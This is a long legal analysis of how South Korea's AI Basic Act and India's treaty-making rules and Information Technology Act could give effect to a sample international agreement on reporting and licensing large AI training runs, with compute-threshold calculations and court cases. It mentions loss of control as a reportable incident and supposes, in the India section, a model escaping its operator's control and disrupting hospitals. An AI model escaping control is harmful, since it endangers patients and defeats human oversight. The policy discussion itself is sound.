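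The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its drafters had merged nineteen bills into one text, and the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee urged members to pass it first and fix any unfinished parts later. Park (2026) recounts this history in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Park, a law professor who had advised the Ministry of Science and ICT against copying the EU's AI Act, thinks the ministry put speed ahead of quality.

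### Who has to comply

The Act applies to "AI business operators", which are companies that either develop and provide AI or use another developer's AI in products or services they offer. A company that trained a very large model only for its own research might fall outside the definition because it would not be providing the model to anyone. Japan's planned amendment has a similar gap.

Under Article 4(1), the Act also covers conduct abroad that affects South Korea's market or users. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* suggests that this may go further than the EU's law, because the Act could apply to an AI system that affects the market only indirectly, even if nobody offers it in South Korea.

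A foreign operator with no address or office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of these conditions:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about 660 million dollars);
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won;
- it had an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea in the last three months of the previous year;
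- the ministry has fined it for defying an order under the Act.

The representative submits the company's safety reports and gives officials someone to deal with who is subject to South Korean law. An American AI lab with a popular chatbot would probably meet the third condition even if it earned little in South Korea.

Article 4(2) of the AI Basic Act excludes AI that is used solely for national defence or security and designated by presidential decree. A company could therefore train a very large model for the armed forces without having any duties under the Act. If it also sold the model to banks, the exclusion would not apply. The sample agreement has no such exclusion, so South Korea would have to negotiate one before ratifying or pass a separate law for military developers.

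### Which models count as high-performance AI

Article 32 sets safety duties for AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level prescribed by presidential decree. Lawyers and officials call these systems high-performance AI. Under Article 24(1) of the decree, a system must meet all three of these conditions:

1. its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
2. it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
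3. its level of risk could have broad and significant effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a database of technology rules, describes the decree very differently. It lists only start dates, the repeal of an earlier regulation and transitional rules for the presidential AI council, and concludes that the final text left out the duties announced in the draft. That conclusion is almost certainly wrong. Everything the entry lists comes from the supplementary provisions, which follow the main articles in a Korean decree. Park cites the final decree's main articles by number. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) does the same, matching Articles 23 to 29 to duties on transparency, safety and domestic representatives. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, also describes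 the three conditions for large systems.

Two invented models show how the compute condition works. Both have a trillion parameters, and their developers train them on 20 trillion tokens. The first model uses all its parameters for every token:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

It passes the threshold and would have to comply with Article 32 if it also met the other two conditions. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 50 billion. Only those parameters count in the estimate:

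6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second model falls short by a factor of about 17, so Article 32 would not apply however capable or dangerous it was.

Park found that no South Korean model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and that only a few American models probably had. He cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimates 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but he calls such figures speculative. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. Newer chips and larger clusters would shorten that time, so a South Korean model could cross the threshold without any change in the law.

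A domestic company could also take on the duties by modifying someone else's model. Eichen explains in an article for the privacy association IAPP that the ministry's guidelines transfer responsibility to a company that substantially changes a high-performance system. Retraining at least a third of the system's parameters can be enough. A Seoul start-up could therefore become responsible for a very large foreign model even if its own training run was small.

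The second and third conditions are harder to apply than the first. Two years after releasing a model, a developer could argue that the technology was no longer state of the art, even though the model would be no safer. The sample agreement's duties on training runs depend on compute alone, so a run could require a report under the agreement but not under the Act.

### What the developer has to do

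Developers of high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results of both measures to the ministry. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials considered South Korea the first country to put such duties into law. That claim is doubtful because the EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

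The ministry's guidelines contain most of the detail. According to Eichen, developers should update their risk assessments every quarter and assign the work to a group independent of the development and marketing teams. They should send the ministry their safety documents within three months of determining that a system qualifies, and further documents within a month if a change increases the risk.

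The guidelines also set deadlines for reporting incidents, which include loss of control over a system. A developer should report to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident, describe its initial response within seven days and report how it resolved the problem within 15 days. These deadlines would suit the sample agreement well, but the guidelines are not legally binding.

Other parts of the Act apply regardless of how much compute is used. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that they will be dealing with AI, and must label its output. Realistic fake images, sound and video need a label that people can recognise, while a machine-readable mark can be enough for other output. These rules could help South Korea carry out an agreement on AI-generated content, but they would provide little information about training runs.

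The Act also sets duties for operators of high-impact AI, meaning systems that are used in sensitive areas such as energy, medical devices, hiring, loans and transport and that can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Operators must have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. They must also provide human oversight and keep records for five years. They only have to make an effort to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

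The ministry has interpreted this category narrowly. If a person with authority genuinely reviews the system's output and makes the final decision, the system usually does not count as high-impact AI. Officials said in January 2026 that few uses qualified apart from highly automated cars. A general-purpose model could therefore be powerful enough to concern the parties to the sample agreement without being high-impact AI under South Korean law.

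### Investigations, orders and fines

Article 40 lets the ministry investigate suspected breaches of the labelling rules, the Article 32 safety duties and the high-impact AI duties. Officials can demand data, enter a company's premises and examine its records. If they confirm a breach, they can order the company to stop or correct it.

The ministry can fine a developer for neglecting its duties under Article 32 only if the developer has disobeyed a ministry order. Companies can face a fine without a prior order if they fail to give users advance notice or to appoint a required domestic representative.

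The law firm Cooley also lists refusing an inspection as grounds for a fine, but the Future of Privacy Forum does not. If the Forum's list is right, a developer could refuse an inspection without risking an immediate fine.

The two accounts also differ on whether the ministry can suspend services that threaten safety, as Cooley describes, or halt practices that break the Act, as the Forum describes. The Forum's version fits better because the article is about investigating breaches. Under that version, the ministry could order a developer that had skipped its risk assessment to complete one, and perhaps to stop further training until it had. It could not stop a developer that had met its Article 32 duties from training, even if officials considered the model too dangerous.

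The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the 290-day training run in the earlier example would cost about $140 million, roughly 7,000 times the maximum fine. A large developer would probably worry more about its reputation or government contracts than about the fine.

The ministry has also promised not to enforce the Act fully until at least 22 January 2027. During this grace period, it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. Shin & Kim say the grace period applies to corrective orders, whereas Eichen points out that the ministry still has the power to issue them. Both can be right, because the ministry has promised restraint but the Assembly has not suspended the law. If the sample agreement took effect during the grace period, the ministry could start enforcing Article 32 without waiting for an amendment.

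### The constitutional limit on decrees

Article 75 of the Constitution requires a statute to define specifically the scope of any matters it leaves to a presidential decree. In a 1991 gambling case, the Constitutional Court struck down a criminal provision that left the executive to define the forbidden conduct, explaining that anyone reading a statute must be able to predict roughly what the decree will contain. The Court accepts looser wording for technical subjects that change quickly, but expects more precision where a rule creates penalties or seriously restricts people's rights.

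The Assembly must also decide the essential points itself. In 1999 the Court considered a law that let the board of the public broadcaster KBS set the television licence fee, subject to a minister's approval. It found the law incompatible with the Constitution because the Assembly had no part in setting the amount, an essential matter for the people who had to pay.

A developer could argue that Article 32 delegates too much, because it gives no figure or range for the compute threshold. The government could reply that the threshold is a technical matter, that the appropriate figure changes with the technology and that the article makes the duties clear. A court would probably accept a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP would be harder to defend, because it would cover small models that a university laboratory could train.

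The president could also amend the decree to remove its two extra conditions, state-of-the-art technology and broad risk, because Article 32's only criterion is compute. Compute alone would then trigger the duties.

Article 32(3) separately lets the ministry specify in a public notice how developers carry out the safety measures and what they submit. South Korean courts can treat such a notice as binding when it fills in details within the limits of a statute, as the Supreme Court accepted in a 1987 tax case. The ministry could therefore require developers to report the compute used, the dates of training and the location of the chips. It could probably also make the guidelines' deadlines for reporting incidents binding, although a developer might object that the statute requires it to submit only the results of its safety measures, not a report on every accident.

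A notice could not easily require a report before training starts, because the duties apply to a system whose compute has reached the threshold, and no such system exists before the run. A lower threshold would help a little. If it were 10²⁵ FLOP, a run planned to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would pass it after using a tenth of its compute, and the ministry could argue that the duties applied from then on.

The government can also add areas to the definition of high-impact AI by decree. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), shows that the new areas must significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The government could use this power to extend existing duties to AI used in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, for example. It could not use it to create a permit system, because the Act requires operators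 of high-impact AI to manage risks but not to wait for approval.

No other provision of the Act authorises a training permit. The table of contents published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists no article on permits for training or on inspections by international bodies. The Assembly's latest amendment added a permit system, but only for universities and companies that want to set up officially recognised AI research institutes. Bans on particular models and fines above 30 million won would also need amendments.

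### Changes since the Act passed

The government has shown it can change the detailed rules quickly. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the public could comment on the original decree from 12 November to 22 December 2025. The president signed it on 21 January 2026, and it took effect the next day.

The Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the main duties had taken effect. Some of it applied from 22 January 2026, and the rest was due to start on 21 July, along with changes to the decree. The ministry published those changes on 21 May and accepted comments until 19 June. In May, Shin & Kim summarised them as covering public procurement, help with the cost of AI services, start-up funding and research institutes. None of them changed the safety duties.

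A more substantial revision may follow. In its February 2026 action plan, the presidential AI council said the Act's regulatory provisions lacked clarity, fairness, enforceability and international consistency. It told the ministry to change the law so that it protects the people AI affects, divides duties more clearly between companies and improves the transparency rules. The ministry has formed a task force, but Park, who worked on the council's proposals, is unsure how many will reach the final bill. The proposals do not include training permits, larger fines or international inspections.

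### Objections and the ministry's replies

Companies have complained mainly about unclear duties and intrusive investigations. The American technology industry group CCIA (2025) argued that "AI business operator" was too broad a term and asked the ministry to separate developers' duties from those of companies that build AI into their services. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, also criticised the broad definitions and called the regulatory triggers blunt.

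Asia Economy reported that the investigation power in Article 40 entered the bill at a single subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024, which added to concerns about haste. Start-ups feared that even one investigation could cripple them. Asia Economy also reported, in *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, that the government considered softening the clause by decree, but complained in the headline that its exceptions had no clear criteria.

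In April 2025, Assembly member Hwang Jeonga introduced a bill to delay the regulatory provisions for three years. It failed to win enough support in committee, and the ministry denied reports that it had decided on a delay. At a hearing in October, Hwang urged the government to relax the provisions on investigations and fines. The Asia Business Daily reported that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon acknowledged the pressure on start-ups and said the government was considering a grace period and other help. The ministry later granted the grace period and opened a help desk for companies.

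Civil society groups think the Act regulates too little. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025), a report for the newspaper Hankyung, quotes them as calling regulation under the draft decree "virtually non-existent". APC, an international network of digital rights groups, complained that the bill had gone through only two subcommittee meetings and that no lawmaker had defended citizens' safety and rights. Korean groups had also wanted the law to ban some uses of AI, as the EU's does.

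Another complaint is that the Act protects the users of AI better than the people it affects. Park gives the example of a company that buys AI software to screen job applicants. In the ministry's interpretation, the employer is the "user" whom the developer must protect, while the applicant, whom the software might wrongly reject, is only an affected person. This would matter if South Korea joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated.

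The ministry has defended the Act as the minimum necessary regulation and described the high-impact AI rules as preparation for future risks. That is a reasonable answer to companies that fear heavy regulation of ordinary products. It is less convincing on high-performance AI, because the ministry chose a threshold that no domestic developer had reached and added two conditions the statute did not require. Park objects to the threshold for a different reason, that the Act does not count compute used after training, while models work on a problem, even though models increasingly gain capability from it.

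### The sample agreement under the AI Basic Act

| Duty | Present rules | Possible by decree or notice | Needs an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Safety documents after a system qualifies | Lower threshold, compute as the only test, more detailed reports | Reports before training starts; clear coverage of models that developers keep for themselves |
| Report serious incidents | A system for monitoring and response; non-binding deadlines for reports | Probably binding deadlines for high-performance AI | A direct fine for concealing an incident; limits on how prosecutors use reports |
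| Train above the limit only with a permit | None | None | The whole permit system |
| Admit international inspectors | None; ministry officials can investigate suspected breaches | None | A right of entry for international inspectors and routine inspections without suspicion |

South Korea would also need clear authority to pass confidential reports to the international body. Article 22 of the Act covers international cooperation, but it belongs to a chapter on developing the AI industry, so it is a weak basis for sending a company's trade secrets abroad. Consent to the sample agreement would give the treaty the same rank as a statute, so a clause expressly allowing the transfer could supply that authority.

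Under the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, the existing reports to the ministry would also mainly cover American models with South Korean users. The ministry would have to lower the threshold to have much to send about training in South Korea.

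## How India makes treaties and gives them domestic effect

Unlike the governments of Japan and South Korea, India's government could sign and ratify the sample agreement without a vote in Parliament. But the agreement would not bind Indian developers until Parliament passed an act to implement it. To carry out a treaty, Parliament can legislate on any subject, including those the Constitution reserves to the states.

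### Who concludes treaties

The Constitution sets out no procedure for making treaties. The government relies on Article 73, which extends the executive power of the Union (the central government) to every matter on which Parliament can legislate. The Union List contains the subjects on which only Parliament can legislate. Entry 10 covers foreign affairs, and entry 14 covers "entering into treaties and agreements with foreign countries" and implementing them.

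Parliament could use entry 14 to regulate how the government makes treaties, but it has never done so. *Treaty-Making Power Under Our Constitution* (2001), a consultation paper by the National Commission to Review the Working of the Constitution, blamed this omission for leaving treaty-making entirely to the executive.

In practice, the Cabinet approves treaties. The ministry responsible for the subject first consults other ministries and works out with the law ministry whether India needs new legislation. Trade agreements follow the same route. Mondaq's *India European Union Free Trade Agreement Concluded After Two Decades of Negotiations* explains that the commerce department seeks the Cabinet's approval and does not need Parliament's.

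Since 18 February 2026, some documents have not needed the Cabinet's prior approval. According to the law firm Fox Mandal's *Cabinet Approval Relaxed for Certain International Instruments*, the exemption covers memoranda, protocols and similar texts signed while the prime minister is abroad or a foreign leader is visiting India. The text must not create binding financial commitments or have "treaty", "convention" or "agreement" in its title, and the foreign ministry's lawyers must vet it. Every six months, the ministry gives the Cabinet a list of what it has signed. The exemption does not apply to texts that must go to the Cabinet Committee on Security, such as agreements on security matters.

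The prime minister could therefore sign a memorandum in Tokyo on exchanging warnings about AI incidents without a Cabinet decision, unless officials considered it a security matter. The sample agreement would need Cabinet approval because of its title alone. Relying on titles is risky because states often use "protocol" for binding treaties. Japan and South Korea avoid this problem by classifying agreements based on their content.

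### The argument over parliamentary approval

The commission's main example of what can go wrong was the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. In November 1993 a 40-member parliamentary committee opposed the main terms of the draft, partly because it expected product patents to make medicines much more expensive. The government signed practically the same text in 1994 without going back to the committee. The commission thought Parliament would find it embarrassing to reject a treaty once the government had concluded it.

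It proposed a committee of about 10 to 15 members from all parties, which would have four weeks to decide whether a treaty should go to Parliament. The government could still conclude simple bilateral treaties alone, but Parliament would take part in major trade treaties from the negotiating stage.

M. A. Baby, a member of the upper house, proposed a constitutional amendment in 1992 to stop treaties taking effect until both houses approved them. Baby told the Rajya Sabha in December 1996 that a compulsory vote would strengthen India's negotiators, because they could tell richer countries that Parliament would reject a bad deal. He said it would also prevent a crisis in which India had accepted a treaty but Parliament refused to pass the laws it required. *Parliamentary Involvement in Respect of International Tax Treaties in India* similarly argues that more effective legislative involvement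 could improve India's bargaining position on tax.

Pranab Mukherjee, a senior politician who later became president, answered Baby in 1997. He recalled that the US Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles after President Wilson had helped negotiate it, and said that India's treaty with Bangladesh on sharing the Ganges would have had great difficulty in Parliament. He also argued that members could hardly examine every treaty when they already passed huge budgets without discussion. Policy Circle's *Trade deal ratification* adds that India has traditionally trusted the executive with foreign policy because it requires speed and confidentiality.

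Parliament can also control treaties politically. In July 2008 left-wing parties withdrew their support from the government over a nuclear deal with the United States, and the government survived only by winning a confidence vote.

Mukherjee's point about workload is persuasive for routine treaties but not for the sample agreement, because Parliament would have to study that agreement anyway to legislate for it. A vote before ratification would let members object while India could still stay out.

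### Article 253 and the powers of the states

Article 253 of the Constitution of India allows Parliament to make any law for any part of India to implement a treaty, agreement or convention with other countries, or a decision made at an international conference, association or other body. It applies "notwithstanding anything in the foregoing provisions of this Chapter" (*Relations Between the Union and the States*), including those that divide subjects between Parliament and the state legislatures.

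The drafters probably wanted to avoid a problem that Canada had faced. In 1937 the Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, held that Canada's federal parliament could not implement treaties on matters reserved to the provinces. Canada could still enter into such treaties, but only the provinces could pass the laws needed to carry them out.

The reference to conferences in Article 253 was a late addition. *Legislation for giving effect to international agreements*, a history of the article, records that India's Constituent Assembly adopted the addition without debate on 14 October 1949. It lets Parliament use Article 253 even without a treaty. For example, Parliament cited decisions of the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment when it passed its main laws on air pollution and environmental protection in the 1980s.

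Parliament could likewise cite the New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026 in an AI act. However, the declaration mainly supports voluntary initiatives, so a court might doubt that requiring training permits implemented it. If the parties to the sample agreement decided to lower the compute threshold in the annex, that decision would be a much better basis for an act.

Parliament could probably regulate AI training itself without Article 253, because Article 248 gives it all subjects that the state and shared lists do not mention. But enforcing the rules would involve subjects on those lists. The states are responsible for police and land, and share responsibility for electricity with Parliament. An AI act might, for example:

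- require state police to help officials seal a data centre where a developer was training without a permit;
- stop local authorities from approving land for a very large data centre until its owner had registered with the national agency;
- require electricity distributors to report sudden increases in a data centre's consumption, which could reveal a secret training run.

A state might object that Parliament was taking over its powers, but Article 253 would defeat that objection if the provisions genuinely implemented the agreement. Article 258 also lets Parliament impose duties on state officials, although the Union must pay the extra costs.

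Courts have considered whether the Union government needs the states' consent to sign a treaty on state subjects. In the Bombay High Court's *P.B. Samant And Others vs Union Of India And Another* (1994), the petitioners tried to stop India from joining the new world trade agreements because the agreements affected agriculture and irrigation, which are state subjects. They relied on a proviso to Article 73 that generally keeps the Union's executive power out of matters on which the states can legislate. The court rejected the claim, reasoning that if Parliament could implement such a treaty, the government could conclude it.

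The commission argued instead that a treaty on state subjects was invalid unless Parliament had first extended the government's power. The High Court's view is more convincing, since entry 14 covers treaties without limiting their subject matter. The commission's reading would also make Article 253 much less useful, because the government could not conclude many of the treaties that the article allows Parliament to implement.

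Article 253 does not let Parliament override fundamental rights, which are in a different part of the Constitution. Article 13 makes laws that violate those rights void. A developer that was refused a permit could rely on Article 19(1)(g), which protects the freedom to carry on a business. Only citizens have this right, so companies usually bring such claims together with an Indian shareholder. A foreign company could instead argue that officials acted arbitrarily and so breached Article 14's guarantee of equality.

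Article 19(6) permits reasonable restrictions on business in the interests of the general public. A court would probably accept a permit system with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, but would be less likely to accept one that let officials refuse a permit without giving reasons.

### When a treaty needs an act of Parliament

The leading cases began as border disputes. In 1958 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan agreed to divide Berubari and exchange small pieces of territory that each country had inside the other. The government argued that the Berubari part of the deal merely clarified the border. The president referred the matter to the Supreme Court of India in 1959, and the court disagreed with the government in *In Re: The Berubari Union and Exchange of Enclaves*. It held that the deal gave away Indian territory, because India had governed Berubari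 as part of West Bengal, and that Parliament would have to amend the Constitution rather than pass an ordinary act.

The court reached a different result in *Maganbhai Ishwarbhai Patel Vs. Union of India & ANR* (1969). After fighting in 1965 over the Rann of Kutch, a marsh on their border, India and Pakistan let a tribunal decide the boundary there. In 1968 it awarded Pakistan part of the area that India had claimed. The petitioners argued that handing over the land would violate their rights to move, live and hold property there. The court held that nobody had clearly fixed this border before, so India was settling a boundary rather than giving up territory. The government could therefore carry out the award by exchanging letters with Pakistan.

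Justice Shah wrote in a separate opinion that Parliament must legislate if a treaty restricts the rights of citizens or others, or changes the law. Otherwise, the government can carry out the treaty alone. The court included this test in its summary of the law in *Assessing Officer Circle (International Taxation) 2(2)(2) New Delhi versus M/S Nestle SA* (2023), a tax case usually called Nestle. The court also cited an earlier opinion that a treaty needs legislation if it involves raising or spending money, or gives the government new powers that courts must recognise.

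### How courts use treaties without an act

In Jolly George Varghese v Bank of Cochin (1980), a court had ordered the arrest of two debtors who had not paid a bank. India had joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids imprisoning people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract. The Supreme Court held that the covenant did not bind Indian courts until domestic law changed. But it interpreted the debt rules in line with the covenant and the constitutional right to liberty, so that courts could imprison debtors only for dishonestly refusing to pay.

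The court went further in Vishaka v State of Rajasthan (1997). Women's groups had brought the case after several men raped a social worker. India had no statute on sexual harassment at work, so the court relied on the Constitution and the UN convention on discrimination against women, which India had ratified in 1993. It issued rules that would apply to public and private employers until Parliament passed a law, which it did in 2013.

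Courts use treaties in this way only if domestic law leaves a gap and the treaty does not conflict with domestic law, according to the University of Minnesota's *India and Treaties*. If an Act of Parliament clearly conflicts with a treaty, judges apply the Act.

Suppose India had ratified the sample agreement but passed no AI act, and a model escaped its operator's control and disrupted hospitals. Patients could ask the Supreme Court to order developers to report such incidents, to protect the right to life. Vishaka gives them some support because the court imposed duties on private employers in that case. It gives less support for requiring training permits, which would restrict a business freedom without clearly protecting any particular person's rights. The court could not create a new crime for either purpose, because Article 20 allows convictions only for breaking a law in force at the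 time.

### Giving effect to treaties by notification

Some Indian statutes let the government give effect to future treaties by publishing a notification in the official gazette, without another vote in Parliament. Section 90 of the Income Tax Act 1961 gave the government this power for agreements that prevent two countries from taxing the same income. Parliament has since replaced the 1961 act but kept the power.

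The Supreme Court explained how strong this power is in Union of India v Azadi Bachao Andolan (2003). Tax officials had been told to accept a certificate from Mauritius as proof that an investor was resident there and qualified for lower taxes under its treaty with India. Campaigners claimed that investors were abusing the treaty. The court upheld the instructions and ruled that a tax treaty, once notified, overrides conflicting parts of the Income Tax Act. Parliament had created the power so that the government could implement such treaties quickly.

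The Nestle case tested whether a treaty could change Indian tax law automatically. In its treaties with the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, India promised to give them any better terms it later offered to another OECD member. India then signed treaties with Slovenia, Lithuania and Colombia, which joined the OECD afterwards. Companies claimed the lower rates, in some cases 5% tax on dividends instead of 10%, and the Delhi High Court agreed.

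The Supreme Court reversed those rulings in October 2023. It held that the better terms needed their own notification, even though the government had already notified the original treaties. It also held that the third country had to be an OECD member when it signed its treaty with India. Switzerland stopped applying its side of the promise to Indian companies from 2025, which shows that a domestic ruling in a government's favour can still damage its treaty relations.

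No existing notification clause covers AI training, but Parliament could include one in an AI act. With such a clause, if the parties to the sample agreement halved the permit threshold, the government could change Indian law within days by issuing a notification. Under the Nestle ruling, the old threshold would apply in India until the government issued it.

A clause for AI would also need more detail than section 90, because tax treaties mostly reduce what people owe, whereas the sample agreement would impose duties and require penalties. Indian courts do not let Parliament delegate its essential law-making functions, so the act itself should define the offences and maximum penalties, as in Japan.

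The United Nations (Privileges and Immunities) Act 1947 already lets the government extend immunities to other international organisations and their staff by notification. The government could use this power to protect the agreement's inspectors from lawsuits, but not to give them a right to enter a company's data centre.

### The United Nations (Security Council) Act 1947

Another statute from 1947 comes closer to what the sample agreement needs. Under the United Nations (Security Council) Act, the government can make orders to carry out measures that the Security Council requires under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and other steps short of armed force. The orders can apply outside India and set penalties for people who disobey them. India has used the act mainly for sanctions, including those against terrorist groups.

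The government could not use this act for the sample agreement, because a treaty between states is not a decision of the Security Council. The act would apply only if the Council identified a threat to international peace and required states to control AI training. That would take nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, would therefore both have to accept limits on their own companies.

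The UN Security Council might act after an AI system caused a disaster. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. If it ordered states to stop unlicensed AI training, the Indian government could ban such training and set penalties without a new vote in Parliament. A developer could still challenge the government's order for violating fundamental rights.

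### Applying the Maganbhai test to the sample agreement

| Duty | Does it restrict rights or change the law? | What the government could do without a new act |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Yes; companies would have to disclose confidential information | Share information that it lawfully holds; require reports in contracts for subsidised computing |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, for any incident that existing law does not already require companies to report | Exchange warnings with other governments |
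| Train above the limit only with a permit | Yes; the duty bans a lawful business activity without official consent | Make limits on training a condition of subsidised computing |
| Admit international inspectors | Yes, for private premises | Admit them to the government's own data centres and grant immunities by notification |

The contract terms in the table would bind only developers that accepted public support, not companies that trained on their own chips or on chips rented from a private cloud provider.

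The permit duty most clearly needs legislation. Article 19(6) of the Constitution allows the state to restrict business only by law, so a Cabinet decision to ratify the agreement would not justify stopping a training run.

The government could still ratify first and legislate later, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parliament could then refuse to pass the necessary act, which would put India in default towards the other parties, as the Supreme Court accepted in Nestle. To avoid that risk, the government could legislate on AI before ratifying, the order Japan normally follows. In an emergency while Parliament was not sitting, it could use an ordinance, a temporary law made by the president on the Cabinet's advice.

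## Binding developers through India's Information Technology Act and its rules

India has no statute on AI. The government regulates AI companies mainly through the Information Technology Act 2000, which Parliament wrote for electronic records, digital signatures and computer crime. Officials can use it to have content removed, block services and demand reports of cyber incidents, but not to require a permit for a training run. In October 2026 the IT minister said that AI's risks now justified a law, but his ministry had not published a consultation paper by 6 December.

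### The four main powers

Four provisions of the Act matter most for AI:

- Section 87 lets the government make rules to carry out the Act, including guidelines for intermediaries, which are services that handle other people's content.
- Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for that content if they follow the guidelines. Lawyers call this protection safe harbour.
- Section 69A lets the government block public access to information on grounds such as national security and public order.
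- Section 70B lets the national cyber agency, CERT-In, demand information from companies and give them directions.

The government can bring rules under section 87 into force without a vote, but must then lay them before both houses of Parliament for 30 days in session. *Section 87 of The Information Technology Act, 2000* (lawx.in) shows that both houses must agree to change or reject a rule, so a government that controls either house can protect its rules.

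### Why safe harbour has little effect on training

An intermediary that ignores the guidelines loses its safe harbour, and courts can hold it responsible for what its users post. This liability is a serious threat to a social network with millions of posts a day, but not to a laboratory training a model.

Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* explains that an intermediary is someone who receives, stores or sends electronic records on behalf of another person. A Bengaluru company that trains a model on its own chips, with data it has collected, is acting for itself, so it is not an intermediary. Even if it were, losing safe harbour would only expose it to liability for unlawful content, and it would have nothing to be liable for because training a large model is lawful.

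A cloud provider that rents out chips is more likely to be an intermediary, because it stores its customers' data. The government might therefore try to make a rule requiring cloud providers to report very large training runs. But a provider that ignored the rule would face little liability for a lawful run. The Act's general penalty for breaking rules that have no specific penalty is at most 100,000 rupees, a little over 1,000 dollars, according to Lexplosion's *Intermediaries may face enhanced fines for data retention breaches from 30.11.2023*. An intermediary or company may also have to pay up to a million rupees in compensation to anyone affected.

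### When a chatbot is an intermediary

The Act does not mention chatbots. In July 2026 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, gave a written reply to a question in the lower house about whether chatbots count as intermediaries, and whether the government would issue separate guidelines for systems that generate content themselves. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, quotes him as saying that the answer depends on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions the system performs. The reply, as ANI reported it, did not promise separate guidelines.

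This leaves the question to the courts. A chatbot that only finds and displays web pages resembles a search engine, which the Act lists as an intermediary. Section 79 is harder to apply to a chatbot that writes its own answers, because it covers information from third parties and generally protects a service only if the service does not select or modify what it transmits.

A developer might avoid the ministry's guidelines by arguing that its chatbot is not an intermediary, but it would then give up any claim to safe harbour, and people harmed by the chatbot's answers could sue it directly. Most companies would probably rather follow the guidelines.

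### The February 2026 rules on synthetic content

The government has used its rule-making power mainly against deepfakes. In October 2025, the IT ministry published draft amendments to its 2021 rules for intermediaries. It notified the final version on 10 February 2026 and brought it into force on 20 February. *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*, an analysis by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates, notes that companies had only ten days to adapt.

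The amendments cover "synthetically generated information", meaning artificial or altered audio, images and video that people could mistake for a real person or event. The ministry's guidance excludes pure text, so the rules on synthetic content do not cover most of what chatbots produce.

Services that let users create or share synthetic content must take reasonable technical steps to prevent the production of prohibited material. This includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, forged documents, deceptive impersonations and content about making or obtaining explosives or weapons. The duty may require a developer to change how its model behaves, but it applies to services that people already use, not to model training.

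Permitted synthetic content needs a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the service used to make it. The draft required labels to cover at least 10% of the content, but the ministry dropped this minimum. Social media platforms with more than five million users in India must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers.

The amendments shortened several deadlines, most of which apply to ordinary content too:

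| Action | Earlier deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or reasoned government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove nudity, sexual content or impersonation after a complaint | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Deal with most other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

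Some newspapers later described these rules as a proposal. *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported on 6 August that the ministry had released them as a draft for consultation. The next day, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) said that platforms would have to meet the three-hour limit if the changes took effect.

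The official gazette shows that both reports were wrong. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), a notice of 26 February, corrects notification G.S.R. 120(E), which the gazette published on 10 February. The confusion probably came from an official statement of 6 August that described the rules again. According to *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026), a report by the news agency PTI in ThePrint, that statement gave February as the date of the government's amendments.

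Singh's criticism of the deadlines is sounder. Three hours gives platforms little time to check whether a video is a deepfake or satire, so they may delete lawful content to protect their safe harbour. A three-hour deadline would suit an emergency warning about a dangerous model better than a judgement about political speech, but the rules only require platforms to remove content, not to switch off a model.

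### Blocking an AI service

Section 69A goes further than the intermediary rules because it lets officials block an entire service. In June 2020 the government used it to ban 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. An intermediary that disobeys a blocking order commits an offence punishable by up to seven years in prison.

The Act defines "information" to include software and computer programmes (BananaIP, *The Information Technology Act, 2000*), so the government could probably block a foreign chatbot, or a website offering the weights of a dangerous model for download. It would need to show that blocking was necessary for one of the purposes the Act lists: India's sovereignty and integrity, defence, state security, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and preventing incitement to certain related offences.

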